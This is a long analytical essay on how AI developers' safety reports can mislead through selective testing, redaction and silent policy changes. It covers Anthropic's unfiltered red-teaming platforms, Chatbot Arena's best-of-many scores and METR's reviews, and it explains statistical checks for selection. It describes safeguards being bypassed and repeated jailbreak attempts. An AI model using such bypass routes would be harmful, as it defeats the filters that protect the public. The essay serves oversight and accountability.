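That conclusion is plausible, but the red-teaming transcripts are its weak point. Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts means, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that there could still be up to about 34 cases in the full set. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise there, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task compared with searching 133 million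 exchanges, though even a careful reader might struggle to tell an attacker from a conscientious tester.

The faulty setting seems to have been an accident, and the February report left the platforms out because nobody had thought of them as a source of risk. Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic left the platforms unfiltered to make its results look better. Because of the discovery, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem.

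Readers of the February report could not have discovered the gap. Even a specialist reviewer can miss such a gap when the developer's report is the only evidence. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report.

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models that were not part of their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, which the contractors could access for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

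## Which tests and results reach the published report

A company that tests all its models still decides how many versions to try, which dangers to look for, under what conditions, and which results to publish. On one well-known ranking of AI models, some developers could do nearly the equivalent of letting one pupil sit the state test 27 times and submitting the best mark, which a head teacher can't do.

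### Many versions, one score

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. By 2025 the AI industry and the press widely treated the ranking as the standard way to compare chatbots.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and withdraw any scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the public ranking was the one customers could use. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation,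 and Meta released a different one.

Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their impression that the site was showing one of their models to too few visitors. Their stake is a reason to treat their account of the site's policies with care, but anyone can calculate the advantage of 27 attempts without relying on that account.

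Imagine that all 27 versions are equally good, so that their scores differ only because of who happened to vote. Measure each score in standard deviations from the average, and write Φ(*z*) for the chance that a single score falls below *z* on a normal curve. The chance that all 27 fall below *z* is then Φ(*z*) multiplied by itself 27 times:

P(best of 27 is below *z*) = Φ(*z*)²⁷

This equals one half when Φ(*z*) is 0.9747, at *z* = 1.95. By luck alone, the best of the 27 therefore has an even chance of landing at least 1.95 standard deviations above the average, and its expected position is 2.00 standard deviations above.

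The site's scale converts that into ranking points: a model with a lead of *d* points wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of contests. If a model wins about half of 1,000 contests, its score has a standard deviation of roughly 11 points.

| Versions tested | Expected luck in the best score, in standard deviations | In points, with 1,000 votes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
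| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

A 22-point lead over an equally good model implies winning 53 per cent of contests against it. This small advantage could move a model several places where scores are close together. The first few versions help most, since three already give over 40 per cent of the luck that 27 do. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and banning the withdrawal of scores. On these figures the ban matters more, because readers who can see all the scores can allow for the luck in the best one.

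The site's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors and that some versions of a model are better than others. In their view, a company that tests many versions and releases the one people like best has found its best model.

Versions do differ, but this removes only part of the problem. If real differences between versions also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best-scoring of 27 will be about 31 points above the average, but about half of that lead will be luck and will fade as new people vote. If the site keeps the 1,000 lucky votes and adds 10,000 new ones, a 22-point lead due to luck shrinks to 2 points. The distortion is therefore largest at launch, when most of the press coverage appears.

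The site's organisers changed their stated policy after Cohere asked about the differences in late 2024. They published a description of their rules and committed to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues say they still saw large differences afterwards. The organisers promised further policy changes after the confusion over Llama 4.

The site also selected which models to show. It had officially listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205. Open-weight models made up 64 per cent of those 205. Because each model's score depends on the opponents it meets, removing some models can make the scores of the others less reliable.

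Trying 27 versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development. It becomes misleading when a company picks the highest score and presents it as a normal measurement. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If 27 versions of a model would each refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests in the long run, the best version on a 500-request test will refuse about 97 per cent by luck, so its failure rate will look like 3 per cent instead of 5. Singh and colleagues did not study safety tests, and their findings are not evidence that any developer has selected safety scores this way. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a version with one set of requests, testing it on a fresh set, and publishing the second result.

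### Which dangers, and under what conditions

Developers also choose which topics to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 developer reports published alongside models with 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously.

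This could be a sensible division of labour, since outsiders can run a bias test on any model they can use. But they can't find out where the training data came from, or how the company treated the workers who screened it, unless the company tells them. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures tended to get low priority unless they helped sell the product or regulation required them. This suggests neglect more than concealment, and it fits the earlier argument that developers report what their readers reward. As a result, the subjects that only developers can report on are poorly covered.

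The conditions of a test can change its result as much as the subject does. All three reports that Reed and colleagues checked against the STREAM standard left out details of how the testers got the best performance from the model. The AAIMES Network, a network of public AI-testing bodies, gives another example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website. A tester may ask each question once, as a typical user would, or ask it in hundreds of ways, as someone determined to get a harmful answer would.

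The difference can be enormous. If a model gives in to 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, someone who tries 100 times will succeed with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A developer could truthfully report a 99 per cent refusal rate for a model that an attacker could still get past by trying repeatedly. Real attempts are not independent, so the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could be lower than a calculation assuming independence would give if the model refuses consistently, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A reader can't begin to estimate that chance without knowing how many attempts the testers made.

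The most important condition for a dangerous skill is usually whether the safeguards were on. Two invented models show why one figure is not enough:

| Condition | Model A: harmful answers per 100 dangerous requests | Model B: harmful answers per 100 dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80 | 5 |
| Trained to refuse | 10 | 2 |
| Trained to refuse, with a filter on answers | 1 | 1 |

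Model A is safe only while its safeguards work. If the filter fails, its harmful answers go up tenfold, and if someone also removes its training to refuse, it will help with most harmful requests. Model B can't do much harm in any condition, because it has little dangerous knowledge. If both developers publish only the last row, the models look equally safe.

Filters sometimes fail, as they did when contractor conversations bypassed Anthropic's biological filters, and the middle row would have been the relevant one in that case. The top row matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

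Publishing only the top row would mislead in the other direction, because ordinary users would never encounter Model A without its safeguards. Publishing both figures shows how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how much the safeguards reduce that danger.

A score on a small test also needs a range around it. AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A developer that publishes both scores without the ranges has reported everything it measured, but readers will see an improvement that may not exist.

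### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Readers of a safety report can rarely compare what a company published with what it knew. They can partly do so for one claim in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, because METR read a private version of the report.

The claim was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a developer's models help it build better models much faster, everybody else has less time to notice a problem and respond. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches it when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

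*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

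The public sentence was true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as true if the estimate had been 1.4, and readers could not tell the difference. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the real figure is above 2 is about 2 per cent at 1.4 and 46 per cent at 1.97, or somewhat less if the estimate tends to be too high, as Anthropic believed. A reader who wants to know whether the company has crossed its threshold would treat those two cases very differently.

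The missing detail affected some conclusions but not others. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later moved closer to this view. Cotra reports that the company said in its early November filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

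This is closer to the case of the Texas schools just short of a rating cut-off than to cream-skimming in the usual sense, because Anthropic did not drop a test or a model. The two wordings do not prove that Anthropic wanted to reassure anyone, since it may have removed the estimate for the commercial reasons it later gave for other redactions. The effect on the reader is the same either way, and Anthropic could have avoided it by printing "just below two".

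### Evidence that only METR saw

METR published its review alongside a much larger study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, between 12 August and 29 October METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It worked from these records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

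Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

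Readers therefore know roughly what was redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text, so her reading shows how much an informed outsider can work out. The published report gives some support for the finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, from an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives none for the finding that AI is the main reason they are still improving at that pace, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of what might slow progress down.

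Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would be a mistake to assume that every redaction hides decisive proof. Brinsa quotes METR's own judgement that readers have to rely on METR "much more than would be ideal".

Even the published part relied on cases that outsiders don't normally have. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Anthropic had ordinary reasons not to release those models, but leaving them out made progress look slower than it was.

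It is hard to say who benefits from these redactions, and a reader cannot infer the motive from their effect, because different audiences want different things. Anthropic let METR's alarming conclusion stand, so it did not bury bad news. But a sceptic who finds the printed evidence thin may dismiss the conclusion, which would suit a company that wanted less regulation. An investor may be pleased to hear that progress has doubled.

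Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

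Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

### The right to veto a review

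METR's October review of a different part of the August report had stricter terms, under which Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments.

That statement is good evidence that the published review reflects what its authors thought. It doesn't show that reviews in general are free of interference, because a veto blocks the whole document, including any sentence that would have disclosed the interference. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the two harshest, readers would see eight, and each could truthfully include a statement that the company had removed nothing. This is a weakness of the terms, not an accusation against Anthropic, and Jurkovic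 and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report, to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though their best guess about the overall risk still agreed with Anthropic's.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a more useful assurance. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no confidential information, but it depends on the reviewer having seen the redacted material and being free to say if something important was removed.

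Outside reviewers can also catch faults unrelated to secrecy. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Its evidence included a survey about Opus 4.6's performance in the company's own work. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which is the same error as assuming that a pupil who missed an exam would have passed. In a survey of ten people, that mistake would turn "none of the nine who answered" into "none of ten", when the tenth might have said yes.

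METR also thought that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. On the published evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. So a company can reach the right conclusion and still publish an inadequate case for it. A gap in a report therefore does not establish that the model is dangerous.

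### Good reasons to withhold

Some material should stay private. AAIMES Network says evaluators should share as much as they can by default, but it accepts three kinds of exception. Test questions about making weapons could help someone make one. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. And if a developer publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them, and the test would then measure memory.

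In each case the danger comes from publishing the test's content, which a developer can usually withhold while still reporting the result. AAIMES Network recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, instead of publishing the questions. To protect a test from contamination, evaluators can publish part of it and keep the rest private. If a model then scores 90 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Even a score may sometimes be sensitive, since an attacker could use it to choose a model, but such cases are probably rare.

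The post also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For example, the public might learn that testers broke through a model's safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts, a government institute might also learn how they did it, and the developer might get every transcript so that it could fix the fault. Byrne's request for a confidential copy fits this distinction.

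Trade secrets are a harder case. AAIMES Network does not discuss them among its exceptions, though it does not claim that its list is complete. There is a safety argument for keeping them, because if faster AI development is dangerous, telling every competitor how to go faster makes the danger worse. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called on companies to slow down. But the same secrecy protects the company's lead, so an outsider cannot tell whether the motive is safety or competition.

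Who gets to see the material is a better guide to why a company withholds it. Anthropic showed METR a great deal that it would not publish, as a company worried only about competitors would. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models either, so showing it the material could help competitors only if the committee leaked it. White did not argue that it might. Byrne had not yet offered confidentiality when Anthropic refused the first request, so Anthropic's answer to the second will be more informative.

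Readers who can't see withheld material can still ask whether the company disclosed the gap and whether filling it would change the conclusion. Anthropic disclosed such a gap when it explained the large jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company as attributing the gains to human research, not to help from AI. Anthropic based this claim on interviews with the people involved, which it called its most direct evidence but also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Readers may not believe the claim, but they know that the interviews are the part they can't check.

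Readers cannot allow for an omission they don't know about. thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August risk report, because the company had volunteered several alarming facts, but only on the condition that it had not silently omitted the worst ones. Even a candid report cannot show that this condition is met. A company with ten bad results that publishes the six mildest will look more candid than a company that has two and publishes both.

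A company that withholds results needs to say how many it left out and on what subject. A vague notice such as "We have omitted some results for security reasons" could cover one duplicated test or the only test that the model failed. Ideally, someone who has seen the missing results would also say whether they agree with the published ones. By that standard, METR handled a serious omission fairly well in its November assessment. The missing evidence was important to its conclusions, and METR said so at the top of the page. The August wording on research speed was worse, though on a much smaller point, because a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have no reason to suspect that the private estimate was almost exactly 2.

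A company can also print a result where few people will notice it. The Next Web observes that most coverage of the August report led with Anthropic's higher rating for the risk of misalignment, but The Next Web considered the eleven months without biological filters the most serious thing in the document. That disclosure was in the fourth section of a 186-page report. Anthropic hid nothing, and the report's length is partly a result of its thoroughness, but a short list of the worst findings at the front would have made the gap much harder to miss.

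Security and reputational motives for withholding results are hardest to separate when a test goes badly. If a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the transcript is both the most dangerous to publish and the most embarrassing. The developer should withhold it. But it can still report that the model failed, how often, and which safeguards were on, because security is no reason to leave those facts out.

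## Detecting selection from published figures

Most readers of a safety report can't question the staff or read the logs, so they have only the report, the company's earlier reports, and what others have published about the same models. Researchers who study schools have often worked with as little, and several of their methods need only published figures. These methods can show that a favourable result may depend on which cases the developer included, but not why the developer chose them.

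### Recomputing results for a common mix

Take two invented developers who each test a model on dangerous requests and count a harmful answer as a failure.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy cases | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on hard cases | 20% | 15% |
| Share of easy cases in its own test | 90% | 50% |
| Published failure rate | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Failure rate if 70% of cases are easy | 6.7% | 5.2% |

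A's published failure rate is just over a third of B's, but only because A tested its model mostly on easy cases.

Standardisation removes this advantage. An analyst chooses one mix of cases, multiplies each developer's failure rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of the mix, and adds the results. With 70 per cent easy cases, A's rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 per cent and B's is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.2 per cent, so the ranking reverses. The same calculation would give the invented schools Hilltop and Riverside equal pass rates. Matching the mix of roads reduced the apparent advantage of Tesla's driving system in the same way.

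The chosen mix of easy and hard cases affects the size of the gap and sometimes the ranking. Here B does better at any mix that includes hard cases, because the two developers do equally well on easy ones. But if B failed 2 per cent of easy cases instead of 1, A would do better whenever more than 83 per cent of cases were easy. A reader who doesn't know what mix real users send can try several plausible ones, and should treat the ranking as unsettled if it changes between them.

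Standardisation is impossible if a developer publishes only its overall rate. Even with a breakdown by difficulty, it can mislead, because one developer's "hard" requests may be easier than another's. Economists and statisticians have argued for years about the same problem in schools.

### The dispute over value-added scores

A *value-added model* is meant to measure what a school or teacher contributes, regardless of which pupils they get. It predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and recorded characteristics, such as poverty. The school's estimated contribution is the average difference between its pupils' actual and predicted scores. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) lists decisions that can depend on the results, including teachers' pay, dismissals and school closures. The statement, as quoted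 by NEPC, an education policy centre, also warns that an effect credited to a teacher may come from factors outside the model.

The difficulty is easy to write down. If *β* is what a school adds to each pupil's score and *ε* is everything else that affects it, then

average score at a school = *β* + average *ε* of its pupils

Adjusting for earlier scores and poverty removes only part of the second term, and the rest stays in the school's rating.

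*Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) shows how much selection can still affect ratings based on pupils' progress. In New York's middle schools, a rating based on the share of pupils who reached the required standard was 0.35 standard deviations higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of white pupils. Rating schools on progress instead weakened that link by about two thirds in New York and a little over half in Denver. Both cities assign some places partly at random, which allowed the researchers to estimate what schools themselves added. This was essentially unrelated to the share of white pupils, so the remaining link in the progress ratings was largely a result of who enrolled.

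*Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) used a check that needs no random assignment. It applied three common value-added models to North Carolina data and found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. Because a fifth-grade teacher can't affect what a pupil learned in fourth grade, the likely explanation is that schools had sorted pupils into classes in ways the models did not capture.

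Adjusted figures such as value-added scores can be wrong about particular schools and still be a much better guide than nothing. *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) compared conventional scores for Boston schools with the results of admission lotteries and found moderate bias. It then simulated replacing the school that had the lowest value-added score with an average one. The affected pupils gained 0.24 standard deviations, about two thirds of the 0.37 they would have gained if officials had known each school's true quality.

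The North Carolina check has a possible counterpart in AI. Suppose developers A and B both publish results for the same old model that neither of them made. If that model fails 10 per cent of A's hard cases and 30 per cent of B's, the two sets differ in difficulty, and reweighting by the labels "easy" and "hard" won't make the developers' results comparable. The check is limited because an old model may fail some requests for reasons that no longer matter, but developers could publish such a figure with little effort.

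### Putting limits on what is missing

Reweighting cannot correct for cases with no result. For those, a reader can work out *bounds*, the lowest and highest values the true result could have.

Suppose a developer should have tested 200 cases, reports on 150, and found 3 failures. It states a failure rate of 2 per cent. If none of the 50 missing cases would have failed, the true rate is 3/200 = 1.5 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 53/200 = 26.5 per cent. In general, with coverage *c* and a reported failure rate *r*,

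lowest rate = *c* × *r*

highest rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*)

The distance between the two is 1 − *c*, so it depends only on coverage. A developer that reports on 95 per cent of its cases leaves a range of 5 percentage points.

School researchers also calculate upper and lower limits when test scores are missing. *The Effect of School Choice* (2006), a study of school admission lotteries in Chicago, found the largest possible benefit of winning by assigning scores at the top of the distribution to winners with missing scores and scores at the bottom to losers with missing scores. Doing the reverse gave the smallest possible benefit. Researchers in Chile could narrow the range for absent pupils by predicting their scores from class marks, but readers of a safety report seldom have comparable data.

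Although the range from 1.5 to 26.5 per cent is wide, a buyer can still ask how many of the missing cases would have to be failures to make the true rate unacceptable. Suppose the buyer will accept a failure rate below 5 per cent. The true rate reaches 5 per cent if 7 of the 50 missing cases are failures. That is 14 per cent of them, seven times the rate among the reported cases. Such a high rate would be surprising if the testers ran out of time and the missing cases are a random remainder, but not if somebody chose which cases to report after seeing the results.

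Outsiders cannot calculate bounds without knowing the size of the eligible set. If a developer reports "3 failures in 150 cases" without mentioning the other 50 eligible cases, readers cannot calculate the upper limit on the failure rate, or even tell that they need one.

### Narrower bounds from trimming

The bounds can be narrowed when the question is how two groups differ, rather than how one group did. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this to study Job Corps, an American residential training programme for disadvantaged young people. An evaluation had randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job, so the wage earners in the two groups were no longer comparable.

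Lee's method has three steps:

1. Find the share of each group that has a result.
2. Take the group with the larger share, subtract the smaller share from it, and divide by the larger. This is the proportion of that group's results that exist only because of the programme.
3. Remove that proportion from the top of the group's results and compare the averages, then put them back, remove the same proportion from the bottom and compare again.

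Nobody knows which results are the extra ones, but they would distort the average most if they were all the highest or all the lowest. Worst-case bounds put the programme's effect on wages, four years after random assignment, anywhere between −75 and +80 per cent. After trimming and allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7 per cent or above 11.2 per cent.

Suppose an AI developer compares two versions of a model by randomly assigning 1,000 dangerous requests to each, and some answers go ungraded because the software crashes. The old version has 800 graded answers, of which 80 are harmful (10 per cent). The new one has 900, of which 54 are harmful (6 per cent). Under worst-case bounds, the new version's failure rate could be anything from 22.6 percentage points lower than the old version's to 7.4 points higher, so these bounds can't establish which version is safer.

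Trimming removes the new version's 100 extra answers before comparing it with the old one. If all 100 were harmless, 54 of the remaining 800 were harmful, or 6.75 per cent. If the 100 included every harmful answer, none of the remaining 800 was harmful. The new version's rate of harmful answers is therefore between 3.25 and 10 percentage points lower than the old version's 10 per cent, before allowing for chance.

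Trimming assumes that assignment is random and that the change of version affects missing results in one direction only. Here, the second assumption means that any request that got a graded answer from the old version would also have got one from the new. That would be false if the new version fixed some crashes and caused others, or if an employee had deleted awkward results by hand, and the true difference could then lie outside the bounds. The bounds apply only to requests that would have had a grade under both versions. Trimming cannot narrow the 1.5 to 26.5 per cent range above, because there is no second group to compare with.

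More complete testing can also make a provider look worse. *Long-Term Educational Consequences of Secondary School Vouchers*, by Angrist, Bettinger and Kremer, found that Colombian pupils who won a voucher by lottery were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely than losers to sit the college entrance exam. Among those who sat it, winners scored only about 0.7 points higher in language, probably because the voucher had brought in weaker pupils who would otherwise not have taken the exam. The paper also compared the roughly 28 per cent of losers who had a score with the top 28 per cent of all winners, which raised the gap to 2.8 points. If the voucher never harmed anyone's learning, as the paper assumed, the true effect on pupils who would have sat the exam without a voucher lies between 0.7 and 2.8 points. A developer that extends its tests to weaker models could likewise look worse in a raw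 comparison with a rival that didn't.

### A second test with nothing at stake

In the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and their results affected how their teachers were judged. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils in similar subjects, with no consequences for them or their schools. If pupils had learned more, their scores should have risen on both tests.

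*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state and national tests in standard deviations, because the tests used different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the national test rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between black and white pupils was shrinking on the state test but growing slightly on the national one.

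Klein and colleagues did not know the cause, but thought intensive practice for the state test, a form of teaching to the test, was a plausible one. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's closely resembled them. Comparing state and national results can miss selection entirely, because when the same pupils are missing from both tests, both scores are too high. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more disabled pupils, which may have inflated even the small gains on the national test.

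In a smaller study of 20 schools, they had found almost no relation between a school's average on the state test and its average on other tests. Lorence challenged this in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, which used data on all eligible Texas pupils and found moderate to high correlations between the state test and another standard test. This is good evidence that the 20 schools were unusual, but it doesn't explain the disputed gains, because coaching that added ten points to every pupil's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

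For AI, the equivalent is to compare a developer's figure with someone else's run of the same benchmark on the same model. Published results rarely allow this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

When there is more than one score, how often the scores disagree depends on the method of counting. Scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 7.2 per cent of pairings with several reporters, but in 51.9 per cent of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same measure. Neither figure is enough to conclude that developers exaggerate, because both count disagreements regardless of whose score was higher.

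A gap can also have many innocent causes. One tester may have worded the questions differently, allowed longer answers, given the model tools or more attempts, or tested a different version of the model. The developer may be better at getting good work out of its own model. Chance can also produce a gap. If two testers each draw 100 questions from a large bank, and the model would get 85 per cent of the whole bank right, their scores will differ by more than 5 points over a quarter of the time.

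Readers could rule out some of these causes if developers published their settings, but they rarely do. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers disclosed none.

Comparing developers helps show whether an independent laboratory's settings explain the gap between its scores and the published ones, much as Klein and colleagues compared Texas with the national trend. If the laboratory uses less generous settings for everyone, every developer's published score should exceed the laboratory's by a similar amount. Suppose four developers' scores are 2 or 3 points higher and a fifth's is 11 points higher. The laboratory's settings don't explain the fifth gap well, though unusual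 settings at that developer might. Publishing the luckiest of many attempts could also produce such a gap, because that score would tend to fall when somebody else repeated the test.

Selection looks a little easier to detect in safety benchmarks than in others. Only 0.8 per cent of safety results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1 per cent for benchmarks of *agents* (models that carry out tasks by themselves). But outsiders do not have access to most of the sensitive tests of biological and cyber skills.

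### Tests that disappear between releases

The studies of Florida's disability labels looked at which students left the tested group once scores began to matter. A reader can check a developer's successive reports for a similar pattern by listing every test in a table, with a column for each release. The scores in this example are invented, and higher is better on every test.

| Test | First model | Second model | Third model |
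|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly dangerous requests | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Refuses disguised requests | 91% | 84% | Not reported |
| Avoids flattering the user | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Admits its own mistakes | 75% | 68% | Not reported |

If a developer reports four tests and its next report omits the two that got worse, this is only weak evidence of selection, because omitting two at random would pick the same two one time in six. A convincing case needs many more results. Suppose a researcher collects 200 results from several companies, of which 40 were worse than the previous model's and 160 were not. If the next reports omit 16 of the 40 (40 per cent) but only 24 of the 160 (15 per cent), chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times, assuming that companies decide separately whether to omit each test.

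Even then, there may be good reasons for the pattern. A developer may retire a test because the questions have leaked into training data or because a harder test has replaced it. Tests also stop being informative when every model gets nearly full marks. Retiring such a test usually removes good results from the report, but on a test of dangerous knowledge, a high score is a bad result. A developer may be right that a bioweapons quiz has nothing more to measure once its model answers every question correctly, but if the quiz is retired, readers no longer see an alarming score. The best evidence of good faith is a report that gives the last result on the old test and the first on its replacement.

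The table also leaves out any test that produced a bad result the first time and never appeared in a report, because the table can show only tests that a developer stopped publishing.

### Promises that change without notice

A developer's safety framework is its public policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do about the results. The framework helps define the eligible set, so if the developer quietly removes a promise to run a test, a later report can omit that test and still look complete.

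In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this kind of change goes unannounced. Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or a few similar features. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

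Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of these changes (30 per cent). For another 134, they identified the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but not what had changed. If both groups count as undisclosed, the share rises to 64 per cent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

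Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. Under the next version of the document, it may do so at its discretion, and its list of twelve changes did not include this one.

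Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included. The difference in what companies disclosed is more telling. On the stricter count, their accounts of the changes did not mention 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings.

The exact percentages are uncertain. AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the gap between 30 and 64 per cent matters. Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the stricter figure to 49 per cent. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and people who write a list of changes may naturally dwell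 on what they added.

The study excludes model cards and system cards, so it shows how companies announce changes to their promises but not whether they drop bad test results. A researcher could apply the same method to safety reports by tracing each test from one report to the next and checking whether the company mentioned any removals. The most reliable aid is a *redline*, a copy of the new text with every change marked. Anthropic published one for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes.

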